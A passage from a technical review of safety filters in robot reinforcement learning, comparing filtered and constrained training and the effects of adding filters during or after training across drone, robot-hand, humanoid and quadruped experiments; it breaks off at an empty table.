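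For complex robots, designers have only approximations of the perfect filter. Oh and colleagues use learned approximations in their experiments. Zhang and colleagues apply the theorem to humanoid robots and acknowledge that, because their filter is also learned, it does not guarantee the behaviour of the controller they deploy.

A robot can also end up outside Ω\*, for example after a hard push. No safe action may exist there, so a filter that looks for the closest safe action has nothing to choose. Zhang and colleagues train a filter network to handle both situations by minimising

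$$\|a_{\text{exec}} - a\|^2 + \lambda\,\max\big(0,\; Q(s,a_{\text{exec}}) + \delta\big)$$

where *a* is the proposed action, *a*ₑₓₑ꜀ is the action the robot carries out, *Q* is the learned safety value and δ is a margin. When safe actions exist and λ is large, the best choice is close to the nearest safe action. When none exist, it is close to the action with the least predicted harm. The remaining excess harm is at most the squared diameter of the action space divided by λ. For an action made of two numbers between −1 and 1, the squared diameter is 8, so λ = 800 brings the predicted harm within 0.01 of the minimum. This bound applies to an ideal minimiser, and a trained network adds its own errors. In one demonstration, a strongly pushed humanoid gives up its balance and falls away from the person it has to protect.

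### A blocked short cut

The optimality result holds only if the filter is active while the policy is being trained. Suppose a short route to the goal earns 10 but crosses a hazard, while a long, safe route earns 7. A policy trained without the filter learns to take the short route. If the filter is then added, it stops the robot at the edge of the hazard, and a robot that stalls there earns 0. Training with the filter active lets the policy learn to take the long route instead.

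| Arrangement | What the robot does | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only, no filter | Takes the short route through the hazard | 10 |
| Perfect filter added afterwards | Tries the short route and stalls | 0 |
| Perfect filter in the loop | Takes the long route | 7 |
| Over-strict filter in the loop | Finds both routes blocked | 0 |

A robot that trains without the filter learns to prefer the short route and keeps trying it after the designer adds the filter. If the filter is present from the start, the short route always earns 0. A robot that takes the short route with probability *p* then earns 7(1 − *p*) on average, so training drives *p* towards zero, as long as the robot tries the long route often enough to discover its reward.

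Both arrangements use the same filter and can use the same learning algorithm. The first finds the best policy and then filters it. Only the second performs the maximization in the theorem, because it finds the policy that is best after filtering.

The over-strict filter's margin is so wide that it blocks the long route too. Training cannot recover the 7, because the filter blocks safe actions and so lacks the second property of a perfect filter. A filter that blocked only half of the safe routes might lower the return a lot or not at all, depending on which routes it blocked.

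The loss from late filtering also depends on how the filter intervenes. A fallback that steered the robot onto the long route would have rescued the policy. But filters that choose the closest safe action ignore the return that follows, which Zhang and colleagues call myopic. *Safety with Agency* mentions another solution, where the robot's task policy uses predictions of what the filter will do. Experiments are needed to measure how much return late filtering loses in practice.

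Changing a filter after training raises the same problem. If engineers narrow the margin and open a middle route that earns 9, the trained robot will probably still take the long route and earn 7. If they widen the margin until the long route closes, the robot may stall and earn 0, even if a third route that earns 5 remains open. The robot stays safe in both cases, but it needs further training to reach the best return.

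### Action aliasing

A filter can also remove information that the policy needs in order to learn. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2026) study filters that replace an unsafe action with the closest safe one. Many unsafe actions have the same closest safe action and so lead to the same outcome, which they call action aliasing.

Suppose the robot's action is a pair of numbers for turning and driving, and near a hazard the filter caps driving at 0.4. The best action is (0.3, 0.1), and the policy currently proposes (0, 0.9). The policy can learn to turn, because different turns still give different results. But it gets no signal to slow down, because the filter changes driving values of 0.8 and 0.9 alike to 0.4. It may settle on (0.3, 0.9), which the filter changes to (0.3, 0.4), an action that is safe but too fast.

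The placement of the filter determines how the signal disappears. Many algorithms train a critic, a second network that estimates the expected return after each action, then adjust the policy in the direction that raises the estimate. If the filter is part of the environment, as in the theorem, the critic evaluates the policy's proposed actions before they are filtered. An accurate critic gives the same estimate for every driving value above 0.4, so the estimate's slope in that direction is zero.

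If the filter is instead the last layer of the policy, the critic evaluates only safe actions. The algorithm then has to calculate how a change in the proposal would change the filtered action, and it multiplies the critic's slope by the filter's derivative. With the cap active, that derivative is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The filter passes a change in turning through in full but removes any change in driving. At a corner of the safe region, where the filter limits both numbers, the whole matrix can be zero, in which case the policy receives no signal.

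Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best attainable return is the same whether the filter is in the environment or inside the policy, so aliasing affects learning but not the optimum. They find that aliasing does more harm when the filter is inside the policy, because the zero in the matrix is exact, whereas a critic is an approximation whose errors may leave a useful slope. They tested this with TD3, an algorithm whose policy always chooses the same action in a given state. Putting the filter in the environment gave clearly better returns on three of four tasks (balancing a quadrotor, managing energy use and steering past obstacles), and several runs with the filter inside the policy failed to converge. On the fourth task, balancing a pendulum, the returns were nearly equal. With A2C, an algorithm whose policy is random and whose critic evaluates states instead of actions, the two arrangements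 produce identical updates.

Aliasing also helps to explain filter dependence, because an agent whose proposal of 0.9 always becomes 0.4 has no reason to stop proposing 0.9.

When the filter is in the environment, the usual remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward for each correction:

$$r - w\,\|a - \phi(s,a)\|^2$$

With *w* = 1, the penalty is 0.25 for a driving proposal of 0.9 and 0.01 for a proposal of 0.5, so training now pushes the policy back towards the safe region. This puts a safety term back in the policy's objective, which a separate filter was supposed to make unnecessary. But the term is less awkward than a penalty for accidents, because the best safe policy never triggers a perfect filter and so is never penalised. In theory, any positive weight therefore leaves the best return unchanged.

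In practice the weight still matters. On the pendulum task, larger weights could reduce returns considerably. On the obstacle task, where the best path runs close to unsafe regions, every remedy slightly reduced A2C's returns. One likely reason is that a stochastic policy near the boundary sometimes samples an unsafe action and is penalized when that action is corrected.

When the filter is inside the policy, a reward penalty cannot correct the filter's derivative, so designers instead add the squared distance between the proposed and the safe action directly to the policy's training loss. This moves an unsafe proposal only to the boundary of the safe region, so in the example driving may stop at 0.4 instead of falling to 0.1. Markgraf and colleagues propose a second critic that evaluates the unfiltered proposals and estimates the total penalty for future corrections. With this estimate,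 the policy can move past the boundary into the interior of the safe region.

Both remedies improved TD3's returns on all four tasks. On each task, at least one matched or beat putting the filter in the environment with a penalty. The second critic did better on the two balancing tasks and on energy management, where the best action is often well inside the safe region, and the direct loss did better on the obstacle task. These results are for the best of four weights, with seven training runs each. Putting the filter inside the policy took 3 to 12 times as much computing time, because the algorithm has to differentiate the filter's optimisation problem. Markgraf and colleagues therefore regard a filter in the environment, even without a penalty, as a strong baseline, and recommend putting it inside the policy only when the higher returns justify the extra computing time.

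## Experiments that set safety filters against constrained training

In theory, an agent that trains with a perfect filter can match the return of the best policy that never fails. Real filters are imperfect and training time is limited, so experiments are needed to compare filtered agents with constrained ones. In four recent studies, the filtered agents had fewer violations than the constrained agents on most tasks, and many of them also performed better. But the filters relied on models, simulators or backup controllers that the constrained agents mostly didn't have.

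### Two driving tasks

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* tests its theorem on a small simulated car in Safety-Gymnasium. In the Goal task, the car drives to a fixed target inside a square wall and must not hit any of four pillars. In the Circle task, it earns reward for driving fast along the edge of a circle. Crossing the wall is a violation in both tasks.

Oh and colleagues trained SAC agents with two kinds of filter and compared them with CPO and with unfiltered SAC whose episodes ended on a violation. They ran each method with five seeds, for 100,000 training steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle.

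Both filters use a fallback policy that Oh and colleagues had already trained to avoid failure. The rollout filter accepts an action if the fallback could then bring the car almost to a halt within 100 steps without a violation. The value filter relies on a neural network's estimate of the safety value, and that estimate can be wrong.

The car had no violations on either task with the rollout filter. It had some with the value filter, but fewer than with either baseline. CPO had the most violations on Goal, and plain SAC had the most on Circle. Plain SAC's violations levelled off as it learned, so ending the episode on failure taught the car to avoid the obstacles, but only after many early accidents.

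On Goal, plain SAC and both filtered agents reached about the same return. CPO's return was much lower after 100,000 steps and caught up only with much longer training. On Circle, CPO's return was still close to zero after 150,000 steps. When it eventually converged, it matched plain SAC and the value filter but stayed below the rollout filter, which had the highest return and learned fastest.

The rollout filter's higher return on Circle must come from better learning, because plain SAC could choose any action the filter allowed. Oh and colleagues suggest that the task's geometry explains the difference. Higher speed earns more reward but makes hitting the wall more likely, so an unfiltered agent spends much of its training on failed attempts. On Goal, the shortest route often misses the obstacles anyway, so the filter has less to prevent.

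The comparison with plain SAC isolates the effect of the filter well, because the learning algorithm and the network are the same. The comparison with CPO changes both the algorithm and the network. CPO learns only from fresh episodes, while SAC reuses stored experience and usually needs fewer steps, with or without a filter. CPO's network had 64 units per layer and SAC's had 256, although the main text describes the models' capacity as identical. A version of SAC with a Lagrange multiplier would have been a better test of whether filters outperform constraints.

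### Hard violations on a quadrotor

*Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) used the same learning algorithm for the filtered and constrained agents. The tasks were to stabilise a pendulum, a pole on a cart, and a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) that moves in a vertical plane. At each decision, the agent chooses a control input and how long to hold it. Longer intervals save computing and communication but give errors more time to grow, so the aim is to make the average interval as long as possible while keeping the system stable.

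The filter uses a simplified model to predict the tilt at the end of the chosen interval. If the prediction exceeds a threshold, a standard feedback controller takes over for the shortest possible interval. The constrained agent has no backup controller, but it is trained with a penalty based on the same prediction. A Lagrange multiplier adjusts the penalty to keep predicted violations within a 1% limit. Both agents use DQN, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action in a finite list.

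The table gives averages over three seeds, with each policy saved at the point in training where its reward was highest. A hard violation is a time step on which the actual tilt exceeds the threshold.

| Task | Interval, constrained | Interval, filtered | Hard violations, constrained | Hard violations, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.304 s | 0.385 s | 7.95% | 0 |
| Pole on a cart | 0.149 s | 0.308 s | 0.00% | 0 |
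| Planar quadrotor | 0.188 s | 0.281 s | 35.40% | 0 |

By the end of training, the constrained agents had become less safe, with hard violations on 43% of steps for the pendulum and 59% for the quadrotor.

These violations are less serious than they sound, because the quadrotor's threshold is a tilt of 9.6 degrees, where the filter would step in, and an episode does not end until the tilt passes 30 degrees. Haroon and colleagues describe the filtered agents as having zero violations by construction, but they prove only that the backup controller never increases a weighted measure of the whole state in the simplified model. They acknowledge that the tilt itself can still grow for a while, so the claim of zero violations also depends on their tests, in which they observed none.

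The constrained quadrotor also far exceeded its own limit, with predicted violations on about 35% of steps against a limit of 1%. The result therefore shows that this multiplier method failed, but not what a constrained agent that met the limit would have achieved. The filtered agent lost 100 units of reward each time the filter intervened, so it was learning from a large fixed penalty as well as from the filter. That combination also worked well in most of Hamilton and colleagues' docking experiments.

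The choice of DQN may explain part of the gap. Haroon and colleagues repeated the comparison with SAC on a quadrotor that moves in three dimensions. The constrained agent had no hard violations, and its average interval was about 0.31 seconds, slightly longer than the filtered agent's 0.302. The filter never intervened in testing. They think SAC stayed away from the threshold because it rewards the agent for varying its actions. This comparison used one seed, and the proof about the backup controller does not hold for this quadrotor. But the comparison shows that a constrained agent can match a filtered one when its learning algorithm suits the task.

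### What filtering costs in return

A filter can prevent every violation and still perform badly if it intervenes too often. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) reports examples of this alongside some clear successes. The shield has to learn how the system moves, and it does so with Gaussian processes, statistical models that attach a margin of uncertainty to each prediction.

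The shield uses a simple backup controller and a region of states that the system cannot leave while that controller is running. Before each action, the shield predicts the states the system would pass through if it took that action and then followed the backup controller for a fixed number of steps. The prediction for each step is an ellipsoid large enough to contain the true state with a chosen probability. The shield accepts the action if all the ellipsoids lie within the safe states and the last one lies inside the controller's region. If the risk is at most 0.0001 per step, the shield guarantees at least a 90% chance of safety over 1,000 steps, provided its model is well calibrated.

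The table gives returns at the end of training, averaged over five runs, for seven of the ten tasks, with the measured probability of staying safe in brackets.

| Task | Gaussian-process shield | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart, stay upright | 200.0 (1.000) | 200.0 (1.000) | 188.0 (0.910) |
| Pole on a cart, reach a speed | 30.7 (1.000) | 152.0 (0.980) | 171.0 (0.811) |
| Car climbing out of a valley | 91.3 (1.000) | −30.4 (0.995) | 73.2 (0.884) |
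| One obstacle, easy position | 32.2 (1.000) | 32.5 (1.000) | 32.9 (1.000) |
| One obstacle, harder position | 22.9 (1.000) | 15.3 (0.939) | 34.2 (0.000) |
| Road with a speed limit | 23.0 (1.000) | 22.9 (0.974) | 22.9 (0.000) |
| One-legged hopping robot | 1,000 (1.000) | 1,005 (0.976) | 624 (0.000) |

No method was safer than the shield on any task, though CPO equalled it on two. The shield's safety came with a much lower return when the cart had to reach a target speed, about a fifth of CPO's. CPO stayed safe 98% of the time on that task, which is the minimum the shield guarantees there. A designer who could accept a 2% failure rate would have good reason to choose CPO.

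In the road task, the shield's return was as high as any other method's, so enforcing the speed limit barely reduced return. PPO-Lagrangian still broke the limit in every test. A constrained algorithm that works properly should keep to a limit that doesn't reduce its return, so this baseline was probably badly tuned or poorly suited to the task, and the shield's better result is weak evidence about constrained training in general.

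The hopping robot's perfect score is also misleading. Its shield intervened at every step, so the backup controller controlled the robot throughout. The robot earned the full 1,000 points for staying healthy over 1,000 steps and nothing for moving forward. Goodall and Belardinelli conclude that performance depends critically on the quality of the backup controller and the size of the region it can protect.

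Goodall and Belardinelli also compared the new shield with model predictive shielding and an extension of it, which both had exact models and ran without noise or disturbances. Among the methods that were always safe, the new shield had the highest return on seven of the ten tasks, counting two ties. Its lead on one of the seven, an obstacle course, was only 0.4, and each method's standard error was about 6. On the task where a cart had to reach a target speed, the extension had a return of 65.1, about twice the new shield's but less than half of CPO's.

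### Slower learning at the bridge

A filter can slow learning when it blocks the easiest route to the reward. In an example from *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025), an agent has to cross a 20-by-20 grid with lava in the way. Each move has a 4% chance of going in a random other direction, and the agent is allowed to fall into the lava in at most 1% of episodes. Without a shield, PPO heads straight for the far side and converges almost at once. With the shield, it learns much more slowly because it has to find a bridge in one version of the task and a long way round in the other.

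This shield allows some risk, so its agents can work to the same limit as constrained ones. It first calculates the lowest achievable probability of failure from every state. The agent then carries a risk budget, which it divides among the possible results of each move. Suppose the budget is 0.05 and a move has a 10% chance of leading to a state where the lowest achievable risk is 0.2. That result uses at least 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 of the budget, which leaves at most 0.03 for the other 90% of cases, or a budget of 0.03 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 0.033 in those cases. If the lowest achievable risk there is higher than 0.033, the agent cannot choose this move with certainty, although it may choose it some of the time.

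Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy trained this way stays within the limit, and that the best one comes close to the highest return possible under that limit when the calculated risks are accurate. The budget also makes the learning problem bigger, because the agent has to choose how to divide its risk as well as where to move. This may be why shielded PPO was slightly slower than plain PPO on the other tasks too, including managing a video-streaming buffer and playing a version of Pac-Man.

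Most of the delay at the bridge probably comes from the safety requirement itself, since plain PPO could ignore the lava. The constrained agents, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, had to respect the same limit as shielded PPO and did worse. Over ten runs per task, both seemed to learn the constraints, but neither earned a good return on every task. Shielded PPO needed at most 100,000 steps on any task.

The tuning may have held PPO-Lagrangian back because it combined a high starting multiplier with a strict limit. The multiplier started at 10, so the penalty for falling into the lava was at least ten times the reward for a successful crossing. With a limit of 0.01, the multiplier also decreases slowly. Under the plain update with a step size of 0.1, an agent that never falls lowers it by only 0.001 per update. The bridge runs had 200,000 steps in batches of 2,048, or about 98 updates, which would lower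 the multiplier to about 9.9. The actual step size may have been different.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues partly checked this by raising the limit to 0.5 and training for longer, with three runs per method. CPO then found the best policy on two simple tasks, though much more slowly than shielded PPO. PPO-Lagrangian still failed on both, probably because its multiplier, which again started at 10, adapted too slowly. Neither CPO nor PPO-Lagrangian converged on the bridge tasks within a million steps.

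Filters can also speed up learning, as they did on the Circle task. Goodall and Belardinelli's agent learned to keep the pole upright more than ten times as fast as CPO and PPO-Lagrangian. However, it practised inside its learned model, so it would have needed fewer steps in the real environment even without a shield.

### Unequal information

In all four studies, the filtered agents started with something that the constrained agents did not have.

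| Study | What the filter had | What the constrained agents had |
|---|---|---|
| Oh and colleagues | A fallback policy trained for 2 million steps, and a simulator for looking ahead | Costs from their own training |
| Hamel-De le Court and colleagues | The transition probabilities of everything relevant to safety | Costs from their own training |
| Goodall and Belardinelli | A backup controller and a region it can protect | Costs from their own training |
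| Haroon and colleagues | A simplified model and a backup controller | The same model's predictions, as a cost |

The fallback policy in the driving experiment took 20 times as many steps to train as the Goal agents. Including those steps, the filtered agents used 2.1 million on Goal, compared with CPO's 100,000. The violation counts also cover only task-policy training, so they leave out any accidents the car had while the fallback policy was learning. Oh and colleagues tried several thresholds for the value filter and kept the one with the highest return and fewest violations, but they ran CPO exactly as released.

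They partly answer this objection by arguing that one filter can serve many tasks. The 2 million steps spread over 20 tasks would come to 100,000 per task, the same as the budget for Goal. Their experiment did not test this, because the two tasks have different obstacles and therefore need different filters. They also point out that they learned the filter from a simulator without any equations of motion, but CPO could have used the same simulator for 2 million more steps.

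Hamel-De le Court and colleagues accept that knowing the safety dynamics is a strong assumption, but note that most work on shielding makes it. Their method needs only the part of the model that affects safety. In Pac-Man, for example, this model can leave out the coins and include only the positions and directions of the player and the ghost, but it still has more than 100,000 states. They suggest that a future version could learn a cautious estimate of the dynamics and improve it during training.

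Goodall and Belardinelli say that the comparison with CPO and PPO-Lagrangian is not directly fair, because the shield makes stronger assumptions. The shield also had to learn some of its information, so it allowed violations early in training, before its models were well calibrated, but none by the end.

When a filter has an accurate model, zero violations mainly confirm that the software works as designed. Safety-Gymnasium does not supply equations of motion, so the rollout filter predicts motion by running the simulator, which makes its predictions far more accurate than they would be for a real car. Testing a filter when its model is wrong is more informative. Haroon and colleagues did this by changing the mass of each system by up to 30% without updating the filter. When the cart and pole were 30% lighter than in the filter's model, the filter intervened on 14% of steps and the average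 interval fell by 37%, but the system remained stable.

### A comparison on equal terms

A fairer experiment would train the same learning algorithm, such as SAC, with a filter in one arm and a Lagrange multiplier in the other. Both arms would have the same network, safety requirement and number of tuning runs. The totals for each arm would include every simulator step and every violation, even those from building the filter.

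The constrained agent would also need access to the information the filter uses. It could receive the safety value as an input or a cost, so that it gets a warning before an accident. Haroon and colleagues did something similar with the predicted tilt. The constrained policy could also start as a copy of the fallback policy, which would prevent many early violations. The researchers should also run the fallback controller on its own. For the hopping robot, that would have shown that the learned policy contributed nothing.

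Some of the filter's advantage would probably survive such a test. A constrained policy can learn from a backup controller, but it cannot hand over control to one in an emergency, and a limit on expected cost still allows occasional failures, however much the agent knows. The existing comparisons are useful to an engineer who already has a good model and a reliable backup controller, and so has no reason to withhold them from the system. They are less useful to someone who has neither, because they don't separate the benefit of the filter from the benefit of the information it uses.

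## Experiments on adding the filter during or after training

A safety filter can be added at the start of a policy's training or only after training ends. In theory, adding it afterward can fail because the policy may keep choosing a route that the filter blocks. In experiments that compare the two, the loss of return from adding the filter after training ranges from none to more than half. Several of these experiments also measure the effect of removing the filter from a policy that trained with it.

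### A drone on a figure-eight course

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues used PPO to train a simulated Crazyflie, a small drone with four rotors, to follow a point moving along a figure-eight. The drone earns up to 1 per step for staying close to the point, so perfect tracking over the 250 steps would earn 250. But the drone must also keep within limits on speed and tilt, and stay inside a box 5% smaller than the figure-eight, so it can't track the point perfectly without leaving the box.

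The predictive filter plans 0.4 seconds ahead, fifty times a second. The filter-trained agents learned with this filter active. They also lost reward in proportion to the square of each correction's size, and started every episode from a state the filter had confirmed as safe. The other agents trained without a filter, either on reward alone or with a fixed penalty for each step that violated a constraint. The table gives results over five seeds and 100 starting states, with standard deviations after the returns.

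| Training | Return, filter on | Return, filter off | Training steps in violation | Control jerkiness, filter on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 ± 17.1 | 222.1 ± 13.7 | 82.8% | 16.4 |
| No filter, penalty 0.1 | 210.3 ± 14.4 | 222.2 ± 10.9 | 67.0% | 4.7 |
| No filter, penalty 1 | 199.1 ± 15.6 | 206.8 ± 14.6 | 74.5% | 3.2 |
| Filter, correction weight 0.1 | 212.6 ± 13.8 | 11.2 ± 15.7 | 0.23% | 9.4 |
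| Filter, correction weight 1 | 214.1 ± 14.0 | 31.2 ± 44.8 | 0.22% | 7.5 |
| Filter, correction weight 10 | 210.7 ± 14.0 | 210.7 ± 50.0 | 0.22% | 3.8 |
| Filter, correction weight 100 | 202.4 ± 13.4 | 202.3 ± 19.1 | 0.22% | 3.0 |

With the filter on, the best filter-trained agents earned 7% more than the reward-only agents and 2% more than the agents with the best penalty. Both gaps are smaller than the standard deviations. Some of that spread comes from differences among the starting states, and every agent was tested on the same set. A small real difference is therefore possible, but these figures do not establish one.

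During training, the filter cut constraint violations to 0.22% of steps, compared with 82.8% with reward alone and 67.0% with the best penalty. A few violations remained because Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues had softened the constraints so that the filter could always find a solution. In testing with the filter on, no agent broke a constraint.

Adding the filter to the reward-only policy after training lowered its return from 222.1 to 200.2. Some of this loss would have occurred even with the filter on during training, because the unfiltered drone earned some of its reward outside the box. Agents trained with the filter reached a return of 214.1 with it on, so about 14 of the 22 lost points were avoidable. A penalty of 0.1 recovered 10 of those 14 points without any filter in training.

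Removing the filter did much more damage, cutting the return of the best filter-trained agents from 214.1 to 31.2. This is a stronger case of the filter dependence seen in spacecraft docking. Raising the correction weight to 10 kept the average return at 210.7 without the filter, although the return then varied widely. Every drone policy still broke constraints without the filter, including those trained with the heavier weight.

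The filter was also not the only source of the 7% gain. When Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested the three training changes separately, safe starting states clearly improved both learning speed and final return, and the correction penalty raised the return and smoothed the controls. Filtering the actions accounted for most of the fall in violations. The agents without a filter did not get the safe starting states, which is one of the faults Hamilton and colleagues found in earlier comparisons. The study also has no constrained agent, because CPO did not converge on the task.

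### Chattering

Adding the filter only after training can also make a robot's movements jerky. Suppose the robot from the earlier examples is driving toward a hazard and the filter makes it brake. Once the robot is slow enough to accelerate safely, the filter allows the policy's next command to speed up, and then has to make the robot brake again. This repeated conflict between policy and filter is called chattering.

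Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measure jerkiness by how fast the control input *u* changes over a flight:

$$\sqrt{\sum_{k} \left\|\frac{u_k-u_{k-1}}{\delta t}\right\|^2}$$

Here δ*t* is the length of a time step. The measure counts every fast change of input, including useful ones, so a value of zero would not be ideal.

In the simulated flights, jerkiness was 16.4 for the reward-only policy, 7.5 for the filter-trained policy with the highest return, and 4.7 for the policy trained with a penalty of 0.1 and no filter. A policy can therefore avoid much of the chattering without training with the filter, as long as its training discourages it from pushing against the limits. In testing, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues also reduced chattering for all the policies by having the filter minimise its corrections over the next two steps instead of one.

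### Computing time and real flights

The predictive filter solves an optimisation problem at every step, which raised the time per training step from 2.3 to 11.6 milliseconds. Agents with filtered actions and safe starts passed a return of 200 in 2.5 times fewer steps than the reward-only agents, but needed about twice the computing time because each step took about five times as long. The saving in steps would matter more on a physical drone, where each step takes the same time with or without a filter and a crash can end the experiment.

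For flights with a real Crazyflie, the agents trained in a more detailed simulator. This simulator was slow, so the filter added only about 14% to the time per step. Each policy then made five test flights with the filter on, flying a flat figure-eight twice in 15 seconds. The highest possible return was 375.

| Training | Return in flight | Control jerkiness | Training steps in violation |
|---|---|---|---|
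| No filter, no penalty | 263.5 ± 7.7 | 237.3 | 47.7% |
| No filter, penalty 1 | 311.7 ± 4.4 | 143.8 | 14.3% |
| Filter, correction weight 1 | 316.1 ± 1.4 | 199.9 | 6.3% |
| Filter, correction weight 10 | 305.5 ± 0.8 | 154.0 | 2.7% |

Training with the filter gave a return 20% higher than training on reward alone, but only 1.4% higher than training with a penalty. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested only one penalty in these flights, so a better one might have matched the filter. They suggest that the gain over reward alone was larger than in simulation because the filter was more cautious, which made the filtered drone behave less like the unfiltered one.

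The caution came from a less accurate model of the drone. The filter's guarantee holds only if the model's error stays below a set bound. The largest observed error was 0.1267, but because there were many outliers, the bound was set at 0.0515, the mean plus three standard deviations. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover flights in which the error exceeds 0.0515.

### Late filters that cost little

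Retraining a policy with a new filter in place can take a long time. Chuang, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters*, trained a robot hand with 16 joints to turn and move an object into one target position after another without dropping it. The objects were a knife, a wineglass, a lightbulb and a rubber duck. Training a policy took 28 to 30 hours for most objects and 42 for the wineglass, while training a filter on top of the finished policy took about 4. The total time spent on filters was higher, because they trained three versions of the main filter for each object, at 2.5 hours each, and kept the best.

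The filter is a network that adds a correction δ to each action the policy proposes. It learns by reinforcement learning, with the policy frozen, and at each step earns

$$r = \frac{1}{1 + w\,\|\delta\|^2/16}$$

until the hand drops the object. A step without a correction earns 1. With *w* = 0.5, a correction of 0.2 at every joint earns 0.98 and a correction of 1 at every joint earns 0.67. The filter therefore learns to make small corrections that prevent a drop many steps later. The network also receives *w* as an input, so an operator can make the filter more or less cautious without retraining it.

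In this arrangement, the filter adapts to the policy, not the reverse. But the filter has no access to the current target, so it cannot detect when a correction moves the object away from that target.

On the real hand, each setup attempted 1,200 targets. When motion-capture cameras tracked the object, the filter reduced the number of drops from 16 to 4, but the share of targets reached also fell, from 95.2% to 91.5%. That share fell further, from 75.6% to 67.2%, when the hand had to get within 1 centimetre and 0.2 radians of the target instead of 2 centimetres and 0.4 radians. When the hand relied on a wrist camera, the filter reduced the number of drops from 88 to 46. Forty of those 46 drops involved the wineglass, which the hand had dropped 51 times without the filter.

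The policy's reward already included a penalty for drops. Chuang and colleagues did not retrain the policy with the filter active or with a heavier penalty, so the study shows that late filtering can require few resources, but not how much performance is lost.

Retraining is sometimes impossible, for example when the filter has to correct a human operator. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built a filter for a robot arm that lifts an open bag of sweets. Actions that lead to a spill are hard to describe with a formula, so the filter learns from camera images. A network called a world model predicts how the scene will change after each action, and a classifier identifies the predictions that contain a spill. Reinforcement learning inside the world model then estimates when a spill is about to become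 unavoidable, and the filter takes over at that point.

Nakamura and colleagues attached such filters to policies that had learned by imitating demonstrations. The filter reduced safety failures by 63.6% compared with the unfiltered policy. In the bag experiments, the same filter corrected a human operator and made a weak policy safer without hindering a good one. It protects only in situations that the world model's training data represent well.

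### A late filter that improves with more data

*Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer* (Findeisen, Hirt and colleagues, 2026) directly tests whether to add the filter during or after training, using a simulated drone in a maze, although the drone learned by imitation instead of reinforcement learning. It copied an expert controller that had a map, while the drone had only laser range sensors and a route to follow. At each time step, the safety layer accepts accelerations inside an ellipse and moves any other proposed acceleration into it. The layer consists of ten calculation steps, each of which ends inside the ellipse.

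One policy was trained with the layer active and another without it. The table shows how many of the 108 flights in each arrangement (over six mazes, six starting states and three seeds) reached the goal.

| Training examples | Layer in training and use | Layer added afterwards | Layer in training, then removed | No layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 102 | 60 | 78 | 90 |
| 20,000 | 90 | 102 | 54 | 90 |
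| About 83,000 | 96 | 102 | 72 | 102 |

With 10,000 examples, adding the layer after training reduced arrivals from 90 to 60. In one flight that Findeisen and colleagues examined, the layer stopped the drone at a bend. Its sensor readings then no longer changed, so the policy kept proposing the same acceleration and the layer kept reducing it to zero. The policy trained with the layer proposed a similar forward acceleration in that position but a different sideways one. Because the ellipse links the two directions, this small difference left enough forward acceleration to get round the bend.

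With more examples, the layer added after training did as well as or better than the layer used during training. The expert's accelerations always lay inside the ellipse, so a policy that copies the expert closely rarely proposes anything far outside it. Even with all the examples, the layer corrected about two fifths of the proposals, but a typical unsafe proposal was only about 2% beyond the edge. A policy trained on reward alone has no safe expert to copy, so more training would not necessarily bring its proposals closer to the safe region.

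Small differences in the table may be noise. Doubling the examples from 10,000 to 20,000 reduced arrivals from 102 to 90 for the policy trained and used with the layer, and extra data should not make a policy worse. Removing the layer after training did more harm, reducing arrivals in every row. The table's only six wall collisions also occurred after removal, with 10,000 examples.

### Policies that gained from training through the filter

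Zhang and colleagues measured the effect in reinforcement learning by removing one part of FAITH, their method for training a policy through a learned filter. Without that part, training ignored how the filter affected the robot. They used three seeds and two simple tasks.

In one task, a point moves along a line and must stay within 1 unit of the centre, but its reward is highest 2 units from it. The best safe controller has a return of −219.37. FAITH achieved −220.64, while the version without training through the filter achieved −230.45. In the other task, a car had to drive in a circle. With FAITH, its return was 19.20 and its safety rate was 100%. Without training through the filter, its return was 8.96 and its safety rate was 98.4%.

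Some of this loss may come from the filter, which was learning at the same time as the policy. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the policy gave the filter worse training data by proposing more unsafe actions. They also trained a new policy through a finished, frozen filter. This policy earned 18.46 in the car task and −221.09 on the line, close to the full method. A designer can therefore finish the filter first and then train only the policy through it.

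On a humanoid robot, a filter added after training did almost as well as FAITH. Zhang and colleagues trained a policy to follow walking commands without safety information, then added a simple filter that adjusts the commands when the robot approaches a protected area. The filter raised the safety rate from 80.37% to 99.71%, while the return fell from 2,428 to 2,362. FAITH reached a safety rate of 99.95% and a return of 2,365. When the robot was also pushed, a more cautious version of the added filter kept it safe in 84.52% of episodes, with a return of 115.5. FAITH kept it safe in 85.45% of episodes, with a return of 80.0.

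Adding this filter after training probably reduced performance only slightly because the filter changed the walking commands, not the joint movements. The policy had already learned to follow many different commands, so the filtered ones were not unusual. But the two filters differ, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of when the filter is added.

### Opponents that exploit weaknesses

Adding the filter after training did worse than adding it during training in a competitive game from *Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026). Two four-legged robots start at opposite ends of a small field and race to reach each other's line. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. In an asymmetric version, one robot attacks and the other defends until time runs out.

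Wu and colleagues' method, S2C, first trains a filter against an adversary that tries to make the robot fail. It then trains the task policy with the filter active and keeps the filter in use after training. They compared S2C with four kinds of agents trained without a filter but with the same learning algorithm, network and training schedule. They then added the S2C filter to those trained agents. The table gives win rates over five seeds, with the percentage of games free of safety violations in brackets.

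| Training of the other agents | Symmetric, no filter | Symmetric, filter added | Asymmetric, no filter | Asymmetric, filter added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
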